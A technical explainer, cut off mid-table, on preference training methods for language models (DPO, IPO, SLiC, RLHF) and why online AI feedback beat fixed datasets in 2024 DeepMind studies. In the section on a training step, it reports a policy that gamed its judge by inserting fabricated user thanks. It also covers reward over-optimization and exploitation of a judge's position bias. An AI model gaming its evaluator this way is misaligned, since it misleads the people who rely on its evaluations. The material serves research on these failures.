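# Why training on a model's own samples beat fixed preference datasets in DeepMind's 2024 experiments

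## Preference training from fixed data and from the model's own samples

Developers train the language model behind a chat assistant in stages. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next, they give it preference training, in which it learns from judgments that one response is better than another. They use this stage to make its answers more helpful and less likely to do harm.

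Preference training can use a fixed dataset or the model's own samples. With a fixed dataset, a developer collects ranked pairs of responses once and trains the model on them. With the model's own samples, the model keeps writing new responses during training, and a person or another model ranks them. Two groups at Google DeepMind compared these approaches in 2024, and training on new responses performed better in both studies. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a second language model to rank the new responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a ranking model trained on the fixed dataset. Tang and colleagues then changed one factor at a time to find the reason for the gap. They found that neither the range and quality of the fixed data nor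 the model's accuracy at ranking responses could explain it alone.

### Ranked pairs and the reinforcement learning loop

A language model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It works token by token, so the probability of a whole response is a product, which Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write as

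$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The products of token probabilities become extremely small for long responses, so training formulas use their logarithms.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of example answers. The resulting model is the SFT policy, $\pi_{\text{sft}}$. Preference training starts from this policy and also uses it as a fixed reference for measuring how far training has moved the model.

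Good example answers are expensive, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. That is the case for the preference pair: a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the pairs do not train the policy directly. They train a reward model, which gives a single response a score $r(x,y)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual link between scores and verdicts, the Bradley–Terry model:

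$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". A response that scores 1 higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded verdicts most probable.

A preference model does a similar job but reads both responses together and returns the probability that the first is better. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained one model of each kind, both with 11 billion parameters, on human comparisons of summaries. The pairwise model agreed with the human choice on 73.2% of held-out pairs and the pointwise model on 71.3%. Preference models also tend to favour whichever response comes first. Tang and colleagues found that a policy in training could exploit even a small amount of this bias, so they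 run their preference model on both orders and compare the results.

In the last phase of RLHF the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sft}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the SFT policy, with the positive constant $\beta$ setting its strength. KL divergence measures that distance:

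$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sft}})=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the SFT policy gives each a probability of 50%, and training shifts these to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2\approx 0.37$. The penalty helps keep responses varied. It also keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately, because optimizing an imperfect score too strongly eventually makes the responses worse (researchers call this over-optimization).

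### Three losses that need no reinforcement learning

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and PPO. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which looks like a dead end. But the equation also runs backwards and gives the reward in terms of the policy, $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward term cancels. What remains is a quantity that any developer can compute from two models and one pair:

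$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Call $m$ the margin. Its first part, the winner's log-ratio, measures how much more probable the winning response has become since supervised fine-tuning, and its second part does the same for the loser. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts $\beta m$ where the difference in rewards used to be and minimises, on average over the pairs,

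$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m).$$

Direct alignment methods update a policy on preference pairs without policy-gradient reinforcement learning. The policy itself serves as the reward model.

DPO has a weakness when the verdicts are one-sided. If $y_w$ always beats $y_l$, the Bradley–Terry model can match that certainty only with an infinite difference in reward. The margin then grows without limit and the pull towards the SFT policy fades, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. This is no rare case, because a dataset with a single verdict per pair makes every preference look certain. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, work with the preference probabilities themselves instead of converting them into rewards. Their method, Identity Preference Optimization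 (IPO), gives the margin a finite target:

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}}=\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the baseline setting of Tang and colleagues, the target margin is $1/(2\times 0.1)=5$. Suppose the winner's log-ratio is $+1.0$, so the policy gives it about 2.7 times the probability it had under the SFT policy, and the loser's is $-0.5$. The margin is $1.0-(-0.5)=1.5$ and the loss is $(1.5-5)^2=12.25$. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $2(1.5-5)=-7$, so a step of gradient descent widens the margin, pushing the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down with equal weight. If the step takes the log-ratios to $+1.2$ and $-0.8$, the margin becomes 2.0 and the loss falls to 9. At a margin of 5, the odds of the winner against the loser are $e^5\approx 148$ times what they were under the SFT policy, and the gradient is zero. Above 5, gradient descent narrows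 the margin.

The loss, like DPO's, depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. It is zero when the winner's log-ratio is $+2$ and the loser's is $-3$, but also when they are $-1$ and $-6$, where *both* responses have become less likely than they were at the start.

The main text of Tang and colleagues' paper gives the IPO target as $\beta/2$, which looks like a misprint for $1/(2\beta)$. Their appendix writes the loss as $(\beta m-0.5)^2$, which is zero at $m=1/(2\beta)$ and equals the loss above multiplied by the constant $\beta^2$. They also state that a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, but with a target of $\beta/2$, a larger $\beta$ would move it further away. Guo and colleagues print $1/(2\beta)$, and both *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn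 Preference Rankings* (2024) give the same target with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$.

Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, which falls linearly to zero and then stays there. Guo and colleagues use the version $\max(0,\,1-\beta m)$. The original by Zhao and colleagues leaves out the SFT policy. It penalizes the model unless the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by at least $\delta$, and it adds a second term that keeps training the model on a reference answer. This second term replaces the KL penalty, which saves the memory needed to hold a copy of the SFT policy.

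| Method | Loss for one pair | Value at $m=1.5$, $\beta=0.1$ | Effect of a growing margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | 0.62 | The push weakens but never reaches zero |
| IPO | $(m-1/(2\beta))^2$ | 12.25 | The push stops at 5, then reverses |
| SLiC (Guo and colleagues' form) | $\max(0,1-\beta m)$ | 0.85 | The push stops at 10 |

Neither the values nor $\beta$ can be compared across rows. After preliminary experiments, Guo and colleagues chose a $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO, 1.0 for IPO and 0.002 for SLiC.

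None of these formulas includes the source of the pair, but the theory behind IPO does. Its loss is derived from maximizing how often a policy's responses beat those of another policy $\mu$, minus the usual KL penalty, where $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the training responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the solution so that $\mu$ and the reference policy appear separately. In principle, then, a developer could keep the verdicts, the loss and the SFT policy the same and still get a different model by changing the source of the responses.

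### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

Two pairs of terms describe that choice, and writers often confuse them. Guo and colleagues distinguish them in an appendix. *Offline* training uses a fixed set of responses and verdicts collected beforehand. In *online* training, the current policy generates responses during training, and a judge (a person, a reward model or another language model) ranks them right away. *On-policy* and *off-policy* refer only to the source of the responses. Data is on-policy if the policy at that training step generated both responses in the pair. All other data is off-policy, including responses from an earlier version of the same model.

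In practice, online training is usually on-policy and offline training is usually off-policy. The reinforcement learning phase of RLHF is online and on-policy, for example, while DPO on a downloaded dataset is offline and off-policy. Other cases are mixed. If a developer samples every pair from the SFT policy, has human raters label the pairs, and then trains on the results, the data are offline but on-policy for the first step, after which the policy is no longer the one that generated them. A developer who mixed fresh pairs with stored ones would be training online and partly off-policy, which Guo and colleagues call possible but seldom done. Periodically replacing a fixed dataset with new samples brings offline training closer to online training, and Tang and colleagues argue that an offline algorithm with a repeatedly updated data stream is effectively an online one.

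Offline data can differ from what the current policy would write for two reasons. Let $\rho$ be the model, or mixture of models, that wrote the dataset, $\pi_{\theta_0}$ the policy at the start of preference training (here the SFT policy) and $\pi_{\theta_t}$ the policy after $t$ steps. The first shift, between $\rho$ and $\pi_{\theta_0}$, exists before training begins if the responses came from some other model. The second grows during training as $\pi_{\theta_t}$ moves away from $\pi_{\theta_0}$. Rafailov and colleagues addressed the initial shift by first fine-tuning on the dataset's winning responses, so that the starting policy resembles $\rho$. Such preparation can't prevent the second shift, because preference training is meant to change the policy.

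Guo and colleagues checked the size of the initial shift with a small test. They took two responses by GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, and one by Google's much newer PaLM 2-S, then measured the probability GPT-2 Large assigned to each. The PaLM response had a clearly lower probability than either of the others. A gap was to be expected between models so far apart in age and ability, and the test provides no evidence about how fast the gradual shift grows.

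Online training does not remove the problem either. The policy now learns from up-to-date responses, but a reward model trained on $\rho$'s responses has to score them. As training continues, the responses of $\pi_{\theta_t}$ look less and less like the reward model's training data, so its scores may become less reliable.

### Why fixed datasets appealed in 2023

Collecting human preferences is expensive and slow, which makes it impractical to have people rate new samples at every training step. Developers therefore collected preferences once or reused existing datasets. Rafailov and colleagues expected DPO users to reuse public datasets, and Zhao and colleagues presented it as an advantage of SLiC that it could learn from 64,000 comparisons of summaries that another team had collected for other models.

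PPO's complexity was another deterrent. PPO typically runs four networks: the policy, the frozen SFT policy, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward. Zhao and colleagues point out that the extra networks take memory that a larger policy could have used, and that generating text during training slows every step. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an NVIDIA system that spread a 22-billion-parameter policy and its other networks over 22 machines with eight GPUs each, and they warn that poorly chosen settings can make the policy collapse. Offline training, by comparison, is close to ordinary fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues report that their own offline methods, which label stored responses with reward scores instead of using a pairwise loss, need around 9% of the computation PPO does.

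The methods that needed less compute also seemed to perform as well as PPO. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the grader, the best of Hu and colleagues' offline methods averaged 7.06, against 7.02 for PPO. Human raters preferred a 770-million-parameter SLiC model to a 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66% of comparisons, though the SLiC summaries were somewhat longer and the advantage largely disappeared at equal length.

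The SLiC result complicates the case for fixed data because the winning model was trained on fresh samples rather than directly on the stored human comparisons. Zhao and colleagues sampled new summaries from their own SFT model and used a ranking model to sort them into winners and losers. This is still offline training, since the samples came from a frozen model, but it removes the initial shift between the data and the model being trained. When they trained on the stored comparisons instead, the summaries kept getting longer without settling at a stable length, which they attributed to the stored text having been written by other models. The scores are weaker evidence. The stored comparisons gave an 83% win rate over the reference summaries and the fresh samples 86%, but the judge was the same type of ranking model that had labelled the fresh samples. When a reward model labelled them instead,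 fresh samples scored 82%, no better than the stored data.

### The same pairs by two routes

Reinforcement learning researchers had known for years that an agent that acts and observes the results tends to beat one that learns from recorded data. Tang and colleagues ask whether this made their own result a foregone conclusion.

Their answer depends on where the reward comes from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that tries something new gets accurate feedback from its environment. A game-playing program that tries a new move, for example, gets the actual result of the game. When a language model writes a new response, the only feedback comes from a preference model, which Tang and colleagues trained on the same pairs as the offline policy. The offline method applies the IPO loss directly to those pairs. The online method first uses them to train the preference model, which then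 ranks new responses for the same loss without any further human judgement. If the quality of the preference signal is what limits RLHF, as earlier work on over-optimization suggested, the two methods might well perform equally.

One could argue that offline training should do as well as online training, or better. The preference model is an imperfect summary of the pairs and has to judge responses unlike those it learned from, so using it adds errors that training directly on the pairs avoids. The derivation of DPO suggests that the two approaches should perform equally, since it arrives at the same optimal policy as RLHF from the same preferences. Language model training also differs from the settings in which offline learning had done badly. The algorithms treat a whole response as one action with one judgment, so they don't have to estimate a long chain of consequences, and the penalty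 for leaving the SFT policy limits how far the policy can stray from its data.

Guo and colleagues' experiments differ from this strict form of the puzzle because their offline models learned from human judgments, while their online models learned from those of PaLM 2-L, a large language model with knowledge that the fixed pairs don't contain. Better results from the online models could come from the fresh responses, the different judge, or both.

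## Comparisons judged by people: online AI feedback against fixed datasets

Guo and colleagues tested their method, online AI feedback (OAIF), with DPO, IPO and SLiC. A language model did the judging, and human raters could hardly have kept up with it. In the helpfulness experiment, the policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 training steps, by which point the run had used about 256,000 samples.

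### One training step

At each step, the current policy writes two responses to every prompt in the batch. PaLM 2-L then receives a text that contains judging instructions, the prompt, and the two responses numbered 1 and 2, and that ends where the answer should go. Guo and colleagues take the probabilities PaLM 2-L assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to one. They repeat this with the responses in the opposite order and average the two results.

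Suppose PaLM 2-L gives response A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.50 when A comes second. The average is 0.65, so A wins. If the judge gave 0.70 to whichever response came first, A would average 0.50 and the bias would cancel. Scoring both orders is worth the extra computation. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, tried several open models as judges and found that they agreed with the human choice 63.03% of the time when the better response came first and 69.30% when it came second. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judging summaries, the figures were 27.53% and 93.80%.

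Once the pair has a winner and a loser, training continues as it would with a pair from a dataset. In the notation of Winata and colleagues, with $m$ for the margin defined earlier, the DPO version of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OAIF}}=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;(y_w,y_l)\sim\pi_{\theta^-}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big].$$

For IPO or SLiC, the corresponding loss takes the place of $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. The only new symbol is $\theta^-$, which stands for the current parameters treated as constants. It matters because the policy now affects the loss in two ways: it sets the margin for each pair, and it also decides which pairs turn up. The exact gradient for a pair $(y_1,y_2)$ with loss $\ell$ would have a term for each:

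$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\,\nabla_\theta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\big].$$

OAIF keeps the first term and drops the second. The second term would let the policy reduce its loss by avoiding pairs that it ranks wrongly, regardless of how good the responses were. OAIF also passes no gradient through the judge, PaLM 2-L, so the judge can be a model of any size or design.

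The policy can still learn unwanted ways to get its responses preferred by the judge. In early helpfulness runs, it began adding a made-up message in which the user thanked it for being so helpful. Guo and colleagues stopped this by instructing the judge, PaLM 2-L, to count such responses as unhelpful. A policy trained on a fixed dataset can't influence the judgments this way, because they already exist.

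### Five ways of training the same model

Almost all the experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a very small model in Google's PaLM 2 family, as the policy, and the batch size was 128. The three tasks were TL;DR, in which the model summarizes Reddit posts, and Helpfulness and Harmlessness, which use data Anthropic collected from conversations with an AI assistant. Each task's dataset includes pairs of responses labeled with human preferences, and these pairs served as the offline training data.

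Guo and colleagues also trained two models with reinforcement learning. The RLHF model used a reward model fitted to the human verdicts, and the RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) model used one fitted to verdicts by PaLM 2-L. A fifth model, which they describe only briefly, combined online DPO with the RLAIF reward model.

| Method | Responses the policy learns from | Source of the verdicts or scores |
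|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed dataset | Human raters |
| RLHF | Current policy | Reward model trained on human verdicts |
| RLAIF | Current policy | Reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's verdicts |
| Online DPO with the RLAIF reward model | Current policy | The same reward model |
| Online DPO with OAIF | Current policy | PaLM 2-L itself |

### The human ratings

People compared responses from the online and offline models and scored their quality out of 5. Online training won on every task and with every loss function. Guo and colleagues report percentages without sample sizes, so the last column gives the smallest whole-number counts that closely match those percentages. These counts are an inference, and any multiple of them would fit equally well.

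| Comparison | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, TL;DR | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 58, 26 and 7 of 91 |
| DPO, Helpfulness | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 58, 21 and 20 of 99, or 293, 106 and 101 of 500 |
| DPO, Harmlessness | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 47, 28 and 3 of 78 |
| IPO, TL;DR | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 35, 17 and 2 of 54 |
| SLiC, TL;DR | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 45, 17 and 1 of 63 |

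Samples this small would still be enough to show which method the raters preferred. If online and offline DPO were equally good at summarizing, a split of 58 to 7 or wider would occur less than once in a billion trials, assuming independent comparisons. Even on Helpfulness, where offline DPO did best, a split of 58 to 20 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because with 91 comparisons the 95% margin of error on the 63.74% is about ten percentage points either way.

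When raters chose among online DPO, offline DPO, RLAIF and RLHF, they preferred online DPO 58% of the time. If all four were equally good, they would have preferred it 25% of the time.

On TL;DR, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model also collapsed near step 3,500, while online DPO held its gains. The human raters saw the best checkpoint of each model, so the collapse doesn't explain the ratings. Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, which is plausible given the amount of training. At 128 pairs per step, 3,500 steps take 448,000 pairs. If the offline dataset was about the size of the 64,000 comparisons that Zhao and colleagues used, the run had gone through every pair about seven times. The online run also reused prompts, but with new responses each time.

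Length is a more serious worry, since people and language models both tend to prefer longer answers and OAIF made the responses significantly longer. Guo and colleagues grouped the responses by length and compared average quality scores within each group. Online DPO still scored higher than the other methods at equal length, so length probably doesn't account for the whole advantage. The groups aren't perfectly matched, though, because a model that usually writes briefly may produce long answers mainly for unusual prompts.

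### Gemini Pro as a second judge

Guo and colleagues mostly used Gemini Pro, another Google model, to judge the remaining comparisons. They avoided PaLM 2-L because the online policy had been trained to produce responses that PaLM 2-L would choose. Across the three datasets, Gemini Pro's judgments matched the human verdict in 70.21% of cases on average, about the same as PaLM 2-L's 70.72%.

Switching the judge from PaLM 2-L to Gemini Pro is only a partial safeguard. For summaries, Gemini Pro followed the same written instructions that PaLM 2-L had used during training, with the same definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. This gives an advantage to a policy trained to meet those definitions. On the main comparison, though, Gemini Pro's results were close to those of the human raters. Gemini Pro preferred online to offline DPO on TL;DR in 82.12% of cases, and the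 human raters' figure was 78%, counting each tie as half a win.

### How much of the gain came from the judge

OAIF changes both the responses and the judge, and it moves the judging into the training run. The new judge could produce a gain by itself, through its consistency as well as its knowledge, because a large model may apply its standards more evenly than a dataset of human verdicts, each made by one rater on one occasion.

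Guo and colleagues repeated the TL;DR experiment with smaller annotator models to test how the annotator affects the results. The table shows how often Gemini Pro preferred the online DPO model to each alternative.

| Annotator for online DPO | Against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.31% | 35.80% | 41.30% | 50.44% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 52.45% | 63.89% |
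| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 82.38% | 87.46% |

Online DPO lost to offline DPO when the annotator was no larger than the policy, lost narrowly with PaLM 2-S, and won by a large margin only with PaLM 2-L. The policy, the loss function and the use of fresh responses were the same in all three runs, so the difference between win rates of 35.80% and 82.12% comes from the annotator. Human raters found the contest with the smallest annotator closer than Gemini Pro did, giving online DPO an average quality score of 3.41, offline DPO 3.46 and RLHF 3.38.

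These runs do not show that fresh responses are worthless. The offline model had learned from human verdicts, while PaLM 2-XS judged from written instructions alone and was probably a much poorer judge. Fresh responses may have made up for most of that disadvantage, but none of the runs measured how large it was.

A smaller experiment further supports the use of fresh responses. Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S on the Helpfulness task with a weaker model, PaLM 2-XS, as its judge. Gemini Pro rated the resulting responses better than those from offline DPO in 59.44% of cases. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, the figure rose to 89.26%. The gain with the weaker judge can't have come from greater general ability in the judge, although its feedback may still have added useful information, since telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. However, people did not rate the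 responses in this comparison, and Gemini Pro may have favored OAIF's responses because they were longer.

The brief run with the RLAIF reward model keeps OAIF's loss and fresh responses but replaces the judge with a frozen model trained on PaLM 2-L's verdicts. This version beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons with full OAIF. Guo and colleagues suspect that the frozen model's scores became less reliable as the policy changed. The model may also have been a worse judge from the start, because it learned from only a limited sample of PaLM 2-L's verdicts. The paper reports no comparison between this run and offline DPO.

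The comparison between RLHF and offline DPO fits less well with the view that fresh responses explain the gain. Both methods learned from the same human judgments, but only RLHF trained on the policy's own samples. Yet RLHF looks slightly worse on TL;DR, with a human quality score of 3.38 against 3.46 for offline DPO. The online model with the smallest annotator also matched RLHF but clearly lost to offline DPO. Because the two methods use different algorithms, the comparison could hide a benefit from fresh samples. Tang and colleagues later removed that difference by using the same loss for online and offline training.

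Guo and colleagues' study does not include offline DPO on the fixed pairs with PaLM 2-L's labels in place of the human ones. Comparing that setup with ordinary offline DPO would have shown the effect of changing the judge, and comparing it with OAIF would have shown the effect of judging fresh responses during training. The labels may already have existed, because PaLM 2-L had to judge a set of pairs to train the RLAIF reward model.

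### Changing the instructions instead of the judge

OAIF lets a developer change what the policy learns by rewriting a few sentences of the instructions to the model that judges its answers. Guo and colleagues trained two more Helpfulness models, asking PaLM 2-L to prefer answers that were "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short". The average response fell from about 120 tokens to about 90 and 40, respectively. With RLHF, the same change would require collecting new preference judgments and training a new reward model.

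Human ratings fell with length, from 4.08 for the original model to 3.72 for the short version and 3.26 for the very short version, only a little above the SFT model's 3.19. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a 40-token answer has less room to help. But the drop also shows how closely the gain on Helpfulness was tied to longer answers, and a comparison at equal length matters most on this task.

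### Other evidence on AI judges

Research outside DeepMind supports the idea that a strong judge can produce much of the gain. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* examines a common recipe in which a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 writes the example answers for supervised fine-tuning and a stronger one such as GPT-4 then gives the feedback. The improvement from the feedback stage came almost entirely from this difference in strength. Fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4 gave better results than the existing two-stage recipes. OAIF with PaLM 2-L also uses a much stronger model for feedback, so some of its gain may have the same cause.

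A larger annotator doesn't always give better feedback, though. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), the annotator's size made little difference to a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, and in some cases a 125-million-parameter model gave better feedback than GPT-4. The small model had been adapted to the task, while GPT-4 was only prompted. Guo and colleagues only prompted their annotators, which probably explains why size mattered so much more in their results. A PaLM 2-XS trained on human verdicts might have done far better than the prompted one.

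Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, came close to running the missing experiment, though with much smaller judges. They trained a model of at most 0.5 billion parameters on 30% of a set of human verdicts and had it label the other 70%. They then trained a larger model offline on those pairs, using either the small model's labels or the human ones. The small model's labels gave better results on Anthropic's harmlessness data, and on the harmlessness and helpfulness data combined. Changing the annotator can therefore improve a policy without any new responses. The evidence is limited, however, because each result comes from a single run, a reward model graded the outputs, and the labels also determined which responses the larger model saw during supervised fine-tuning.

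A weak judge can do more damage online than these offline results suggest. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues ran online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with judges ranging from DeBERTa, a small older language model, to the GPT-5 family. Policies trained with DeBERTa as the judge often won more than 90% of comparisons with their SFT models when DeBERTa also judged those comparisons, but some of these policies lost more than ten percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. With Skywork, a much stronger reward model, win rates were only about 50–60%, but the policies kept more of their ability. Oh and colleagues did not train an offline model for comparison, so their results don't show whether a fixed dataset would have been safer.

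### Later tests of OAIF

He and colleagues repeated the comparison on open models. They trained Qwen2-7B, from Alibaba's Qwen family, using feedback from a 72-billion-parameter model in the same family and training code from the open-source library TRL. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with those of its SFT model on 1,000 test prompts. The win rates below are averages over three runs with different random seeds, and lengths are in characters.

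| Method | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, human verdicts | 67.17% (160) | 81.34% (275) | 77.91% (115) |
| Online DPO, AI verdicts | 78.47% (207) | 89.77% (654) | 83.55% (45) |
| Online IPO, AI verdicts | 76.33% (206) | 79.74% (649) | 84.89% (43) |
| Online SLiC, AI verdicts | 78.29% (207) | 90.86% (667) | 83.99% (44) |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on all three tasks, by 5.6 to 11.3 percentage points. These margins can't be compared directly with Guo et al.'s human ratings, because here each model was judged against the SFT model rather than against the other. He et al. write that every online method except PPO levelled off above offline DPO, but their table of best checkpoints also shows online IPO slightly below offline DPO on Helpfulness.

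Length is again a problem in the Helpfulness results, where online DPO's answers were 2.4 times as long as offline DPO's. He and colleagues read the long answers as a sign of over-optimization. TL;DR offers a cleaner comparison with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, which learned from scores that the large Qwen model gave to the policy's own responses. RLOO's summaries averaged 162 characters and offline DPO's averaged 160, so length can't explain why RLOO's win rate of 80.23% was 13 points higher. PPO, trained on scores from the same judge, reached 65.87% on TL;DR and 72.86% on Helpfulness, both below offline DPO. He and colleagues blame its sensitivity to settings that they had trouble tuning.

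Direct Advantage Regression, the method their paper is named after, asks the judge to score each response from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two. It then trains the policy on its own responses, giving more weight to those that score above the average for the same prompt. It had the highest win rate on every task, with 98.27% on TL;DR, 92.67% on Helpfulness and 85.84% on Harmlessness. Scores also agreed with human preferences more often than choices did. For the 72-billion-parameter judge, agreement on TL;DR was 74.97% with scores and 71.35% with choices. Online methods that learned from scores needed between a third and a fifth as many annotations as online DPO, IPO and SLiC. So OAIF, by asking its judge only to choose between two responses, misses information that the judge could have supplied.

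He and colleagues found that OAIF's advantage holds on other models, but their results have the same confound as the original study because the offline model learned from human judgments while the online models learned from those of a large AI model.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compares online and offline DPO using the same Skywork reward model to score responses for both. The online version, adapted from Guo and colleagues, used 16 responses per prompt. Both versions trained EuroLLM-9B and were tested on a set of Danish tasks. Offline DPO improved on the starting model by about 0.6 points by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO never moved more than 0.2 points from the starting level. *CroCo* explains this by saying that online training keeps pushing the policy towards whatever the reward model overvalues, whereas offline training uses the reward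 model once, to label the data. Results on one model and one language can't establish that explanation, and the reward model may simply have been inaccurate at scoring Danish.

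## A simulated comparison with the same preferences and the same loss

Tang and colleagues removed the difference in judges that complicates Guo and colleagues' results. Their online and offline policies use the same labelled pairs and the IPO loss. They scored the results with a large model instead of human raters, an idea they took from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

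### A model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far a developer can optimize a policy against a reward model before the responses get worse. Human raters would have cost too much, because the effects are small and each curve needs many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as the winner. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against one of these proxies and used the gold model's scores to measure the true quality of its responses.

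As training went on, the proxy's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. This fall is over-optimization. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, with a height of $b\,d$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, for example, the gold score is 1.45 at $d=2$, reaches 1.79 at $d\approx 4.5$ (a KL divergence of about 20) and drops to 0.79 at $d=10$.

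Random error in the proxy can't explain the drop by itself. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy's score is then a real gain in quality, so quality still improves. Gao and colleagues expect the decline to come mainly from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

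A policy trained offline has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimize. The finite set of preference pairs is an imperfect measure of quality, so the policy can keep fitting those pairs better while its own responses get worse.

### One set of labels, two policies

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets: OpenAI's summary comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and Chat Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers side by side. All their models were Google's T5X models. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the original labels and then used it to relabel the same pairs. From then on, they treated the golden model's preferences as the truth.

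The policy has 770 million parameters. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train it on the pooled responses from all four datasets, both winners and losers, for about three or four passes through the data. They wanted preference training to start from a policy that writes reasonable responses similar to those in the pairs. This also removes much of the initial shift between the fixed data and the policy, which would otherwise have been an easy explanation for poor offline results.

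The offline policy learns directly from the relabelled pairs. The online policy generates responses to prompts from the same dataset and learns from how a proxy preference model judges them. The proxy model also has 770 million parameters and is fitted to the relabelled pairs. Tang and colleagues chose IPO over PPO because IPO doesn't require a value model, and because PPO needs on-policy samples and so has no obvious offline version.

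| | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
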